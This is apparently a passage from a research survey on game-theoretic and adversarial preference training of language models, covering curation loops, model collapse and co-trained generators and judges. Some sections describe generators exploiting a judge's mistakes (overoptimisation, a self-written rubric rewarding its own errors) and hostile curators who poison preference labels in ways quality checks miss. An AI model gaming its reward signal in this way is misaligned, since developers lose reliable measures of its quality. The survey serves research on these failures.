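The follower's task is easier than a player's in the simultaneous game, because it only has to improve on an answer it can see. Without a KL penalty, neither player needs to randomise. If some answers in the circle lose by more than others, the leader picks the one that loses by the least. In the Sunday example, all three lose by the same margin, so the leader can pick any of them and wins only 20% of the time. The game settles, even though the leader's answer still loses to one of the others.

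Pásztor and colleagues hope to gain a way of improving answers after training. Suppose a population is split equally among the three rankings, and one user privately prefers A. Three independent draws from the equal mixture include A 70% of the time. One answer from the leader followed by two from the follower covers all three options, so it always includes A.

In experiments with a half-billion-parameter model, the leader did about as well as a model trained with Nash-MD (50.3% against 49.7%), while the follower's revisions were preferred to Nash-MD's answers with an average score of 59.4%. A larger follower did better than its leader on a benchmark where a language model picks the preferred answer, but it satisfied only 61.9% of prompts with checkable instructions, against the leader's 71.7%. The starting model also followed instructions less well when asked to revise an answer, so training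 may not have caused this gap. The method's convergence guarantee covers only the average of all rounds.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove that the latest pair of models converges in a leader-follower game with KL penalties if the follower adapts faster than the leader. Their proof, like that of Munos and colleagues, assumes that each model is a table of probabilities that training can adjust individually.

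The follower can be something other than a language model that writes answers. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) includes a Stackelberg design in which the generator leads and the reward model follows. In *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the follower is an imaginary adversary that shifts the preference data in the most damaging way it can, up to a distance $\varepsilon$ from the data collected. The leader's shortfall against the best possible model then grows at most in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The method starts from 2,000 human-labelled pairs, and the model labels the rest itself. The guarantee holds only if the true preferences lie within $\varepsilon$ of those labels, and a bias that the model applies to every pair could easily make the distance larger than $\varepsilon$.

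### What the proofs take for granted

In real training, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, because all answers depend on the same weights. Training also uses a few sampled answers per prompt instead of the exact win rate of every possible answer. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a convergence guarantee for players in zero-sum games who see only sampled payoffs. At its rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds.

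Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly optimise win rates, including Nash learning, performed worse in practice than their theoretical advantages over DPO would suggest. They also found that how well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. For a developer, which equilibrium a method aims at may therefore matter less than whether training gets close to it.

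The convergence results for the preference game also assume that the judge's preferences stay fixed. If the two competitors judge each other, the game changes each round, and none of the guarantees in the table applies. Even for the easier problem of learning fixed preferences during training, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes theoretical results as scarce.

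A fixed judge can still be wrong. Munos and colleagues argue that a model which compares two answers directly depends less on its training data than one which scores each answer separately, but they acknowledge that this holds exactly only with unlimited data and a perfect model. SPPO's judge has just 0.4 billion parameters. *RSPO* (2025) warns that over many rounds SPPO can drift towards answers that such a judge assesses inaccurately.

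If a judge reverses a random 24% of its verdicts, every margin of victory shrinks by about half, but the equilibrium does not change. Systematic errors do change it, as when a judge slightly favours the claim that the Moon does not rotate, so that this answer beats every other 55% of the time. The equilibrium policy then gives the false answer every time. This policy still meets the theoretical guarantee of winning at least half its contests against any opponent, and a better algorithm would only reach it sooner.

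Formenti and colleagues tested an ensemble of five preference models on new comparisons, using another language model's verdicts as the standard. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of the comparisons overall, with an error rate of 8% where its members agreed most and 40.6% where they disagreed most. Disagreement does not reveal mistakes that all five models share.

Their leader-follower game uses this disagreement to search for the judges' mistakes. The follower is trained to write answers that make the five models disagree, and the leader to write answers that prevent it. Training raised the share of generated pairs that were both misjudged and high in disagreement from 4.4% to 9.6%, although the share of all pairs that were misjudged fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. Formenti and colleagues suggest relabeling the high-disagreement pairs, but have not yet tested whether retraining on them makes the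 judges more reliable.

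## What repeated selection does to the range of outputs, in theory

Equilibrium results describe where training could end up. Another line of theory follows how a model's outputs change each round as it retrains on the ones selected according to a preference. Researchers call this selection "curation". Most of the experiments use image generators, and the training is simpler than DPO because the model only imitates the preferred outputs and learns nothing from the rejected ones. This makes the effect of selection on variety simple enough to work out almost by hand.

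### One model and one fixed preference

Suppose a model writes two kinds of answer. Kind A makes up 90% of its outputs and kind B 10%, and a judge prefers B to A 75% of the time. In each round the model writes two answers per prompt, the judge picks one, and the model learns to produce A and B in exactly the same proportions as in the picked answers.

If B's share starts at 10%, both answers are Bs 1% of the time, so a B wins. One answer of each kind comes up 18% of the time, and B wins three quarters of those. B's share after one round is therefore 1% + 13.5% = 14.5%. In general, a share $b$ becomes $b^2 + 2b(1-b)\times 0.75 = 1.5b - 0.5b^2$.

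| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of B | 10% | 14.5% | 20.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 95.1% |

After that, A's share roughly halves every round and B's approaches 100%, even though A still wins a quarter of the judge's comparisons. A weaker preference for B would only slow this down. If B won just 51% of the time, it would still take over, but it would need about 110 rounds to reach half of the outputs.

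Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove this for any number of kinds. The judge sees $K$ outputs and picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule to more than two options. The probability of output $y$ then changes as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}\sim p_t}\!\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_j)}}\right]$$

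With $K = 2$, the multiplier is twice the output's win rate against the current model. In the example, B wins 72.5% of its contests in the first round, counting a tie with another B as half a win, so its share grows by a factor of 1.45.

As $K$ grows, the multiplier approaches $e^{r(y)}$ divided by its current average. B's odds then triple every round, so its share rises from 10% to 25%, 50% and 75%. After $t$ such rounds, selection has multiplied each output's original probability by $e^{t\,r(y)}$, up to rescaling. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1/t$ has exactly this solution, so ten rounds of selection are equivalent to $\beta = 0.1$. Each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty, even if nobody changes a setting.

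Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the first model gives some probability to outputs with the highest score, the distribution converges to the first model's own distribution restricted to those outputs, and the probability of all others approaches zero. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions relative to each other, and an output that the first model could never produce never appears.

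Before that point, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The improvement depends on having good and bad outputs to choose between, and repeated selection reduces the difference between them.

The theorem assumes unlimited samples. If the best kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 outputs and a round draws 5,000, there is a 61% chance that the round contains no such answer. The model may then stop producing that kind of answer before the judge has evaluated one.

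Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When selection favoured images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, selection favoured images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, regardless of class. The class shares still drifted apart, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge can therefore favour some kinds of output even when its selection criterion doesn't mention them.

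### Keeping some original data

Now suppose that half of every round's training data comes from the original 90/10 mixture. B's share settles where

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5b - 0.5b^2)$$

which gives about 17%. The strength of the preference now affects the destination as well. If B won only 51% of comparisons, it would settle at about 10.2%.

That is an improvement if A and B are two good styles, because the original data keeps A among the outputs. But if B is the correct answer and A is a common mistake, the model still makes the mistake 83% of the time.

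Ferbach and colleagues prove both halves of this trade-off. When every round includes original data, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value, and the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds $-\log(1 - \lambda(K-1))$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of curated to original data. The KL bound applies only if curated data makes up less than $1/K$ of the training data. In the example above, $K = 2$ and half the data is curated, so the bound is infinite, although B gets no further than 17%. On CIFAR-10, with one third of the data curated, the ten classes kept roughly equal shares while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

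### Two selectors

A second selector with different tastes does not necessarily protect variety. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs first and the public then selects from what the retrained model produces. If both rank the same outputs highest, everything else disappears exponentially fast. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the overlap survives, which is a smaller set than either selector would have kept on its own.

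When the owner and the public have no favourite in common, Falahati and colleagues conclude that the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. That conclusion depends on how the two selections are combined. Suppose each selection multiplies an output's probability by $e^r$, where $r$ is the output's score, and both selections feed into the next model. If the owner scores three outputs 2, 1.5 and 0 and the public scores them 0, 1.5 and 2, the totals are 2, 3 and 2. The middle output, which is neither the owner's favourite nor the public's, then takes over regardless of who selects first.

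Their general result is an impossibility theorem. If the two selectors have different favourites, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve what only one of them likes best, give both equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model.

### Two models that train on each other's outputs

In these results, however many selectors there are, only one model learns. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, extend the theory to two models. In each round, model $i$ trains on a mixture

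$$P_i = \lambda_i^{R} R_i + \lambda_i^{S} S_i + \lambda_i^{H} H_i, \qquad \lambda_i^{R} + \lambda_i^{S} + \lambda_i^{H} = 1$$

where $R_i$ is real data, which never changes, $S_i$ is generated data without selection, and $H_i$ is generated data that people have selected. Some fraction of both $S_i$ and $H_i$ comes from the other model. If that fraction is zero for both models, the system splits into two separate loops.

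A stable point is a pair of models that retraining leaves unchanged, because each already fits the data that the pair generates. To find out when training reaches one, let $a_i$ be the most that model $i$ can move in a round for each unit that the pair moved in the round before. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, $a_i = L_i\varepsilon_i/\gamma_i$. The factor $\varepsilon_i$ measures how far the training data shifts when the models change, $L_i$ how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to that shift, and $\gamma_i$ how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Their condition for convergence then simplifies to

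$$3a_1 + a_2 < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_1 + 3a_2 < 1$$

Two equally sensitive models must each have $a_i$ below one quarter. If both have $a_i = 0.1$, the distance to the stable point shrinks to at most a third of its previous value each round. The guarantee holds whether the models update simultaneously or in turn.

Real data helps because it does not change with the models, so a larger share of it makes $\varepsilon_i$ smaller. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models' shares of real data exceed some threshold below 100%, there is exactly one stable point and training converges to it. Above the threshold, the gap between each model's average reward and what it would get from training on real data alone is at most proportional to its share of generated data. This limits how much curation can help as well as how much it can harm.

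The theorem's weakness is $\gamma_i$, which comes from an assumption called strong convexity. This assumption requires the loss to curve upward in every direction at no less than a fixed rate, like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not meet this requirement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify for modern networks and that they leave out errors from finite samples. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to work out how much real data a language model needs.

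### How more curation can lower alignment

For a single model, more curation by the preference that also measures success always helps. With two models it may not. Zhang and colleagues define a model's alignment $J_i$ as the average reward of its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, according to its own users. They then raise the share of curated data for model 1 slightly and ask how the stable point moves. The effect on model 1 is the self-influence, and the effect on model 2 is the cross-influence:

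$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \lambda_1^{H}} = \frac{\langle \nabla J_1,\; M_1\, g\rangle}{1-\lambda_1^{H}}, \qquad \frac{\partial J_2}{\partial \lambda_1^{H}} = \frac{\langle \nabla J_2,\; M_2\, C\, g\rangle}{1-\lambda_1^{H}}$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the curated data alone would push model 1, and $\nabla J_i$ is the direction that would most improve model $i$'s alignment. The matrix $C$ converts the push on model 1 into a push on model 2, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ account for the models' continuing reactions to each other. The brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways.

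The self-influence can turn negative in two ways. Part of model 1's curated data may come from model 2 and reflect what model 2's users like, in which case $g$ itself points the wrong way. Or the push is good and the echo reverses it. Suppose extra curation directly raises model 1's accuracy by 1 point but makes its answers 2 points less detailed. Model 2 learns from those answers, and each point of lost detail costs it 0.9 points of accuracy. Model 1 then learns from model 2 and loses 1.8 points, so it ends up 0.8 points less accurate than before. (The numbers are invented.)

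Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a caption writer and an image generator train on each other. Curation pushes the caption writer by $(1, -1)$, where only the first coordinate counts towards its reward, and the echo turns this into $(-0.5, -2.5)$, reversing the sign of that coordinate. But the models in this example would never reach their stable point by retraining, because each pass around the loop multiplies part of any deviation by about $-1.6$. In linear systems of this kind that meet the convergence condition, the coupling is so weak that the echo can turn the push by at most about 4 degrees. Conflicting preferences therefore look like a more realistic danger than the echo alone, which can cause a reversal only if the coupling is stronger than the theorem covers or the original push had almost nothing to do with the reward.

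The main experiment trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, rewarding warm colours in one and cool colours in the other. Each round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more curated images, which raised its curated share to 60%.

The extra curation raised the warm model's reward as long as that model took no more than 30% of its generated data from the cool one. It lowered the warm model's reward in the setting where the warm model took more than that and the cool model depended less on the warm one. The cool model's reward generally fell when all its generated data came from the warm model, and was close to zero or negative whenever at least 40% did. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither produced many high-reward images, and extra curation made little difference.

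Some images in these runs were almost a single colour. Zhang and colleagues call the experiments stress tests, which is fair because preferences for warm and cool images are about as opposed as two preferences can be. The experiments show that backfiring is possible, but not how often it would happen with ordinary disagreements.

The one experiment with language models had a different outcome. Two half-billion-parameter Qwen models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, were each trained only on data generated by the other. Measured by its own reward, each model barely changed on its own task but improved on the other's kind of text. The tests that a developer would normally run did not detect this shift.

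### Selectors who work against the users

Some selectors may be hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a fraction $\phi$ of selections follows a hostile score $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the users' score $r$, then with many candidates per choice

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{r}} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{\tilde r}}\right]$$

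A judge that gets a certain share of its verdicts systematically wrong would have the same effect.

In the earlier example with kinds A and B, suppose users prefer B three to one and hostile selectors prefer A three to one. If fewer than 25% of selections are hostile, B still takes over completely. If 30% are hostile, B settles at 90% of outputs, and if 50% are hostile, it settles at half of outputs. If more than 75% are hostile, B disappears.

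Wei and Zhang prove that the average of $e^r$ keeps rising if the two groups' scores are positively correlated across the model's outputs, and that this guarantee fails if the correlation is negative. Positive correlation is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because in the example the correlation is negative throughout and a small hostile minority still changes nothing in the long run.

Attackers do far more damage when they choose which preference labels to reverse than when they reverse labels at random. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and Zhang reversed 20% of the labels. When they picked the labels at random, the generator still produced a fair share of the images that users liked best, although results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm picked the labels whose reversal would do the most harm, the generator drifted to the classes that users liked least. The images did not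 look noticeably worse, so a check on image quality would have missed the attack.

Adding real data did not fix this, because it pulled the outputs back towards the mix of classes in the real data, which differs from what users prefer.

### Preferences that change with the model

All of these results hold the preferences fixed, which rules out judges that are themselves in training. The nearest theory for that case concerns human users whose tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe the users' taste by a vector $w_t$, which moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the average features of the model's outputs in each round:

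$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,\bar f(p_{t+1})$$

If a model trains only on curated outputs, any one output can replace all the others and become the one users like best. An output takes over if its initial share is large enough and users' initial tastes are close enough to it, an effect that Wei and colleagues call winner lock-in. With a fixed preference, the best-scoring output wins, so the outcome reflects somebody's judgment. When preferences change in response to what users are shown, that judgment may itself be a product of the model's early outputs.

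Training on enough reference data, drawn from a fixed outside distribution, leaves only one possible endpoint. But the proof requires a very large amount of it. If the best-liked output is at most $e^2$ (about 7) times as likely to win as the least-liked, the proof allows curated data to make up no more than about 0.3% of the training data.

In practice, far less reference data was enough. With 90% reference images, CIFAR-10 runs that began with a preference for airplanes and runs that began with a preference for cats both kept the ten classes roughly equal. Without reference images, the first kind of run went from 10% to over 95% airplanes in 20 rounds, and the second ended with cats. These runs are weak evidence that changing preferences cause lock-in, because preferences moved only 1% of the way per round. About 82% of the starting preference remained at the end, and a fixed preference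 would have produced nearly the same collapse.

The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four disfavoured classes to keep at least 8% of outputs. Reference data spread evenly over all classes did not achieve this when it made up 50% of the training data, but reference data weighted towards those four classes did so at 33%.

### Collapse without any selection

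Variety can also disappear without selection. *Model collapse* is the usual name for the decline of models trained on earlier models' outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces it to three sources of error: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best model available.

The first source alone leaves a single kind of answer if the process is repeated often enough. If a kind makes up 1% of outputs and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of that kind, which is then lost permanently. With the 90/10 mixture and no judge, B has a 10% chance of being the kind that survives, but with the judge from the first example and large samples, it is almost certain to be.

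Researchers dispute how much this matters outside the laboratory. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming results rest on the unrealistic assumption that each new model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. They also point out that the number of rounds until only one kind of output is left grows in proportion to the number of samples per round, so with web-sized data it would take trillions of successive models.

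Mathematical results support the distinction between replacing data and keeping it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises an earlier result for linear regression, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the last, but stays bounded if all data is kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result, which concerned the average error, to one that holds with probability one. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) puts the upper bound at about 2.6 times the initial error in its own setting.

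The disagreement is partly over what counts as collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, an error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the score had risen, while another cited the same graph as evidence that keeping old data avoids collapse. There is also a real disagreement about the effects. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Dohmatob and colleagues, who hold that the damage persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect rare kinds of data to be lost, though they do not know how many or how fast.

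The newest result gives each side something. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that repeatedly estimates a bell curve from a growing pool of real and generated samples, without knowing which is which. If $\alpha_t$ is the generated share of the samples added in round $t$, and $w_t$ is the fraction of the pool that these new samples make up, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

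$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\, w_t = \infty$$

Any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, satisfies this. With no fresh real data, the squared error of the estimated mean never disappears, but it stays below twice its initial value. If at most half the data is generated, the error falls about as fast as with purely real data. Above half, it falls much more slowly. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of the data is generated, and about $10^{15}$ times as much when 99% is.

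These reassurances apply poorly to models that train on preference pairs. Replacing all the data is unrealistic for the web, but the basic training cycle does it every round by sampling fresh answers and dropping the old ones. Keeping old data also protects much less against selection than against random loss. In the first example, B reaches half of the outputs in the fifth round if each round replaces the data. If the data from every earlier round stays in the pool, B takes about 135 rounds to reach half, but it still ends at 100% because the original data becomes a shrinking share of the pool.

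When a model learns from other models, even a large share of real data may not prevent collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes three models that learn only from one another, and a fourth that trains mostly on real data but takes some of its data from one of the three. The fourth model can collapse too, so with two competing generators, real data in one model's training mix may not protect it if its opponent has none.

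## Experiments with a generator and a learned judge

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the generator's answers change, so several groups have trained the two together. Without new human labels, these groups need another way to decide which answer in each pair is better. Some assume that a reference answer is better than the generator's, and others assume that the generator's latest answer is better than an earlier one.

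### Generative adversarial networks

The idea comes from image generation. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image $x$ is real. They train on opposite sides of one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

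The discriminator increases this expression by giving high probabilities to real images and low probabilities to generated ones. The generator decreases it by producing images to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. The images need no human labels because the origin of each one is known.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

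where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the image in the real data and among the generator's outputs. If an image is three times as likely in the real data, $D^*$ is 75%. If the generator matches the data exactly, $D^*$ is 50% everywhere and the generator has nothing more to learn from it.

GANs are hard to train on images and harder still to train on text. An image generator learns from how the discriminator's score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. A word cannot be changed slightly, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". From about 2017, researchers avoided this problem by using the discriminator's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. But one score for a whole text carries much less information than a correction for every pixel, and early systems used small models. Preference training later made it routine to train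 large language models on a single score per answer, which removed much of the obstacle.

Another way around the problem is to compare the models' internal representations, which change smoothly, instead of the text. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train discriminators on these representations, using the answers in a fixed preference dataset. Most other recent methods still judge the text and use the judge's verdict as a reward or as a source of labels.

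### Reference answers against fresh samples

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) was an early attempt to carry the GAN over to preference training, with a reward model as the discriminator:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_r) < \eta_2, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \eta_1$$

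Here $\pi$ is the generator, $r$ is the judge's score, and "gold" stands for the reference answers. One model is trained to increase the difference in scores and the other to decrease it. The limit $\eta_1$ serves the same purpose as the usual KL penalty. The limit $\eta_2$ keeps the judge's preferences $Q_r$, derived from its scores with the Bradley-Terry rule, close to human preferences $P$.

In practice, the judge trains on two kinds of preference pair. Ordinary human-labelled pairs enforce the constraint. In the other kind, the reference answer is always chosen and a fresh sample from the generator is always rejected, regardless of their quality.

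The researchers trained the judge on 20,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the generator, a seven-billion-parameter model, on another 66,000. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers because human ones were too expensive. About 5,000 requests failed because the conversations violated OpenAI's content policy, and the researchers used stock refusals as the reference answers for those. The method therefore gets outside signals from both human preference pairs and the answers of a much stronger model.

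| Judge | Accuracy on human test pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| Round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Round 1, human pairs only | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| Round 1, no constraint to human preferences | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Round 3, updated from the previous judge | 64.2% | 0.093 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true. An error of 0.031 means the probabilities are off by about 3 percentage points.

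Most of the improvement in accuracy came before any competition. The round 1 judge, trained on samples from a generator that had not yet been updated, gained 3.7 of the 4.5 points, and later rounds added only 0.8. More human labels would have helped more, since a judge trained on all 86,000 prompts with their human labels reached 72.3%.

The constraint to human preferences was essential. Without it, the judge only had to tell GPT-4's writing from a smaller model's, which it could do by style alone. Its accuracy on human pairs fell to 56.6%, and the researchers considered the judge too poor to train a generator.

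The judge was normally retrained from the base model in every round. When the previous round's judge was updated instead, the generator did better in the second round than with any other judge, but training failed in the third. By then the updated judge's calibration error was three times that of a retrained judge.

After one round of DPO with the adversarial judge, a Llama-2-based generator won 74.2% of comparisons against its starting model, lost 14.9% and tied the rest. When trained with the ordinary judge instead, it won 68.9%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so answers that resembled its own may have had an advantage.

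The three-round experiment used a weaker training method, in which the generator imitates the best of its own four samples. After one round, this method scored 1.27 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.70 for direct imitation of GPT-4's answers and 2.09 for DPO with the adversarial judge. The game therefore made better use of GPT-4's answers than direct imitation did, but only with DPO.

### Treating the newer answer as the better one

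Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use no reference answers in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They first train the generator with DPO on pairs ranked by the judge. Then, for each new prompt, they sample one answer from the generator before the update and one from the generator after it. They label the later answer as preferred and train the judge on these pairs, along with some that the judge labelled itself.

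This can create a feedback loop. The generator has just learned to write what the judge scores highly, including answers the judge scores highly by mistake. If the judge's mistakes make the later answer worse, the new label still marks that answer as better, and the judge learns to repeat the mistakes.

Shi and colleagues add two safeguards. They compare saved versions of the generator with its predecessor, keep the one that wins most often, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. They also discard pairs in which the judge scores the later answer much lower than the earlier one. Both safeguards rely on the same judge, so neither can catch an answer that the judge overrates.

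Over two generator updates, the method still raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with GPT-4 as judge. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed judge reached 47.2%, even though its generator had more training prompts. However, the generator's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.2% to 70.7% with the method, and DPO with a fixed judge lowered it slightly more.

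The judge's average score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole gain came from the reasoning category, which went from 86.4% to 95.7%, while the other three categories barely changed on average.

A longer run tests the assumption that the later answer is better:

| Generator update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the new generator | 63.5% | 67.3% | 65.1% | 57.7% |
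| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 34.7% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 40.3% |

Even after the first update, the judge failed to prefer the new answer for more than a third of the prompts, which made many labels doubtful by its own standard. After the fourth update, the judge still favoured the new generator overall, but the benchmark score had dropped by 4.6 points. Further training on the rule would have taught the judge to prefer a generator that had got worse.

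The 60% threshold caught this decline, but Shi and colleagues chose it based on the first update's 63.5%. A 55% threshold would have missed the decline.

The rule also seems to add little information beyond the judge's own scores. When the researchers used those scores to pick the better answer instead, the generator scored less than one point lower on AlpacaEval 2, and the judge scored slightly higher on RewardBench. The main outside signal is the starting judge, which had already been trained on existing preference data. J-Zero's trained judge depends on a similar rule.

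### Training the criteria instead of the judge

In Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, the judge stays frozen and the criteria change. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model both answers prompts and writes a rubric for each one. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters then scores the answers against the rubric. Training switches between answering and rubric writing every 50 steps. A rubric earns

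$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(a^+) - J(a^-)\big) + 0.3\,F$$

where $J$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1 under that rubric, $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric that leads the judge to score the chosen answer 0.9 and the rejected one 0.4 earns 0.65.

The pairs again depend on the assumption that newer answers are better. The chosen answer comes from the current model and the rejected one from the model 20 to 100 steps earlier. Li and colleagues also tried other automatic rules, such as choosing the answer that was written with access to the rubric. The method needs no human labels or reference answers, so the frozen judge is the only outside signal during training.

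Training made the rubrics more specific. The share of criteria that name specific values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's rubric gave credit for a correct method, a correct calculation and so on. The trained rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144, which is much easier for a small judge to check. But the same model writes the rubric and the answer, so if it gets the area wrong, the rubric can reward the same mistake.

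The trained generator averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 67.5% when the untrained model wrote the rubrics and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 did. About nine tenths of the advantage over GPT-4.1 came from a single coding benchmark. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.3%, one point less than training both roles together.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, while the trained rubrics scored only 46.0%. Most questions in the benchmark offer four answers, so guessing gives about 25%. Surprisingly, the generator trained on the reward model's scores averaged 59.7%, the lowest of all. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which the generator learns to write answers that a fixed judge scores too highly.

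With a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell to 22.1%, about the level of guessing, but the generator it trained still averaged 67.9%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well it trains a generator. This also makes it harder to assess how much the rubrics contribute.

### Reference answers as the only reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original GAN design with much larger models. In its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), the judge sees a prompt and one answer and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. Apart from a format check, that probability is the generator's only reward. The generator reasons before answering, but the judge never sees the reasoning.

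The experiments tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, using the checker only to evaluate RAL and not to train it. The table compares RAL with imitating the reference answers and with reinforcement learning that uses the checker as the reward. The puzzle row shows average reward, which includes some partial credit.

| Task | Imitation | Checker as reward | RAL, small judge | RAL, large judge |
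|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

A judge can learn about correctness this way because the references are never wrong, so any sign of an error shows that an answer came from the generator. For instance, $1234 \times 5678$ must end in 2 because $4 \times 8 = 32$, so an answer ending in any other digit must be the generator's. Once the generator gets the last digit right, the judge has to find another clue. In the multiplication runs, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, as GAN theory predicts when a generator matches the references.

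RAL's lead over the checker on the first two tasks is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. On chemical formulas, simple imitation beat every other method. The best results on the puzzles and the formulas also required judges several times larger than the generator. The outside signal is strong, because every prompt came with a correct answer. One program computed the products, and another checked the puzzle solutions that GPT-5.5 wrote.

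Bou and colleagues also trained a generator to write abstracts of research papers without telling it which subject to write about. The real abstracts used as references were all biomedical. In a comparison run, the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract next to each generated one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts described microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic in ecology. With a judge that kept training, nearly all the generated abstracts were biomedical, and their variety returned to about its original level.

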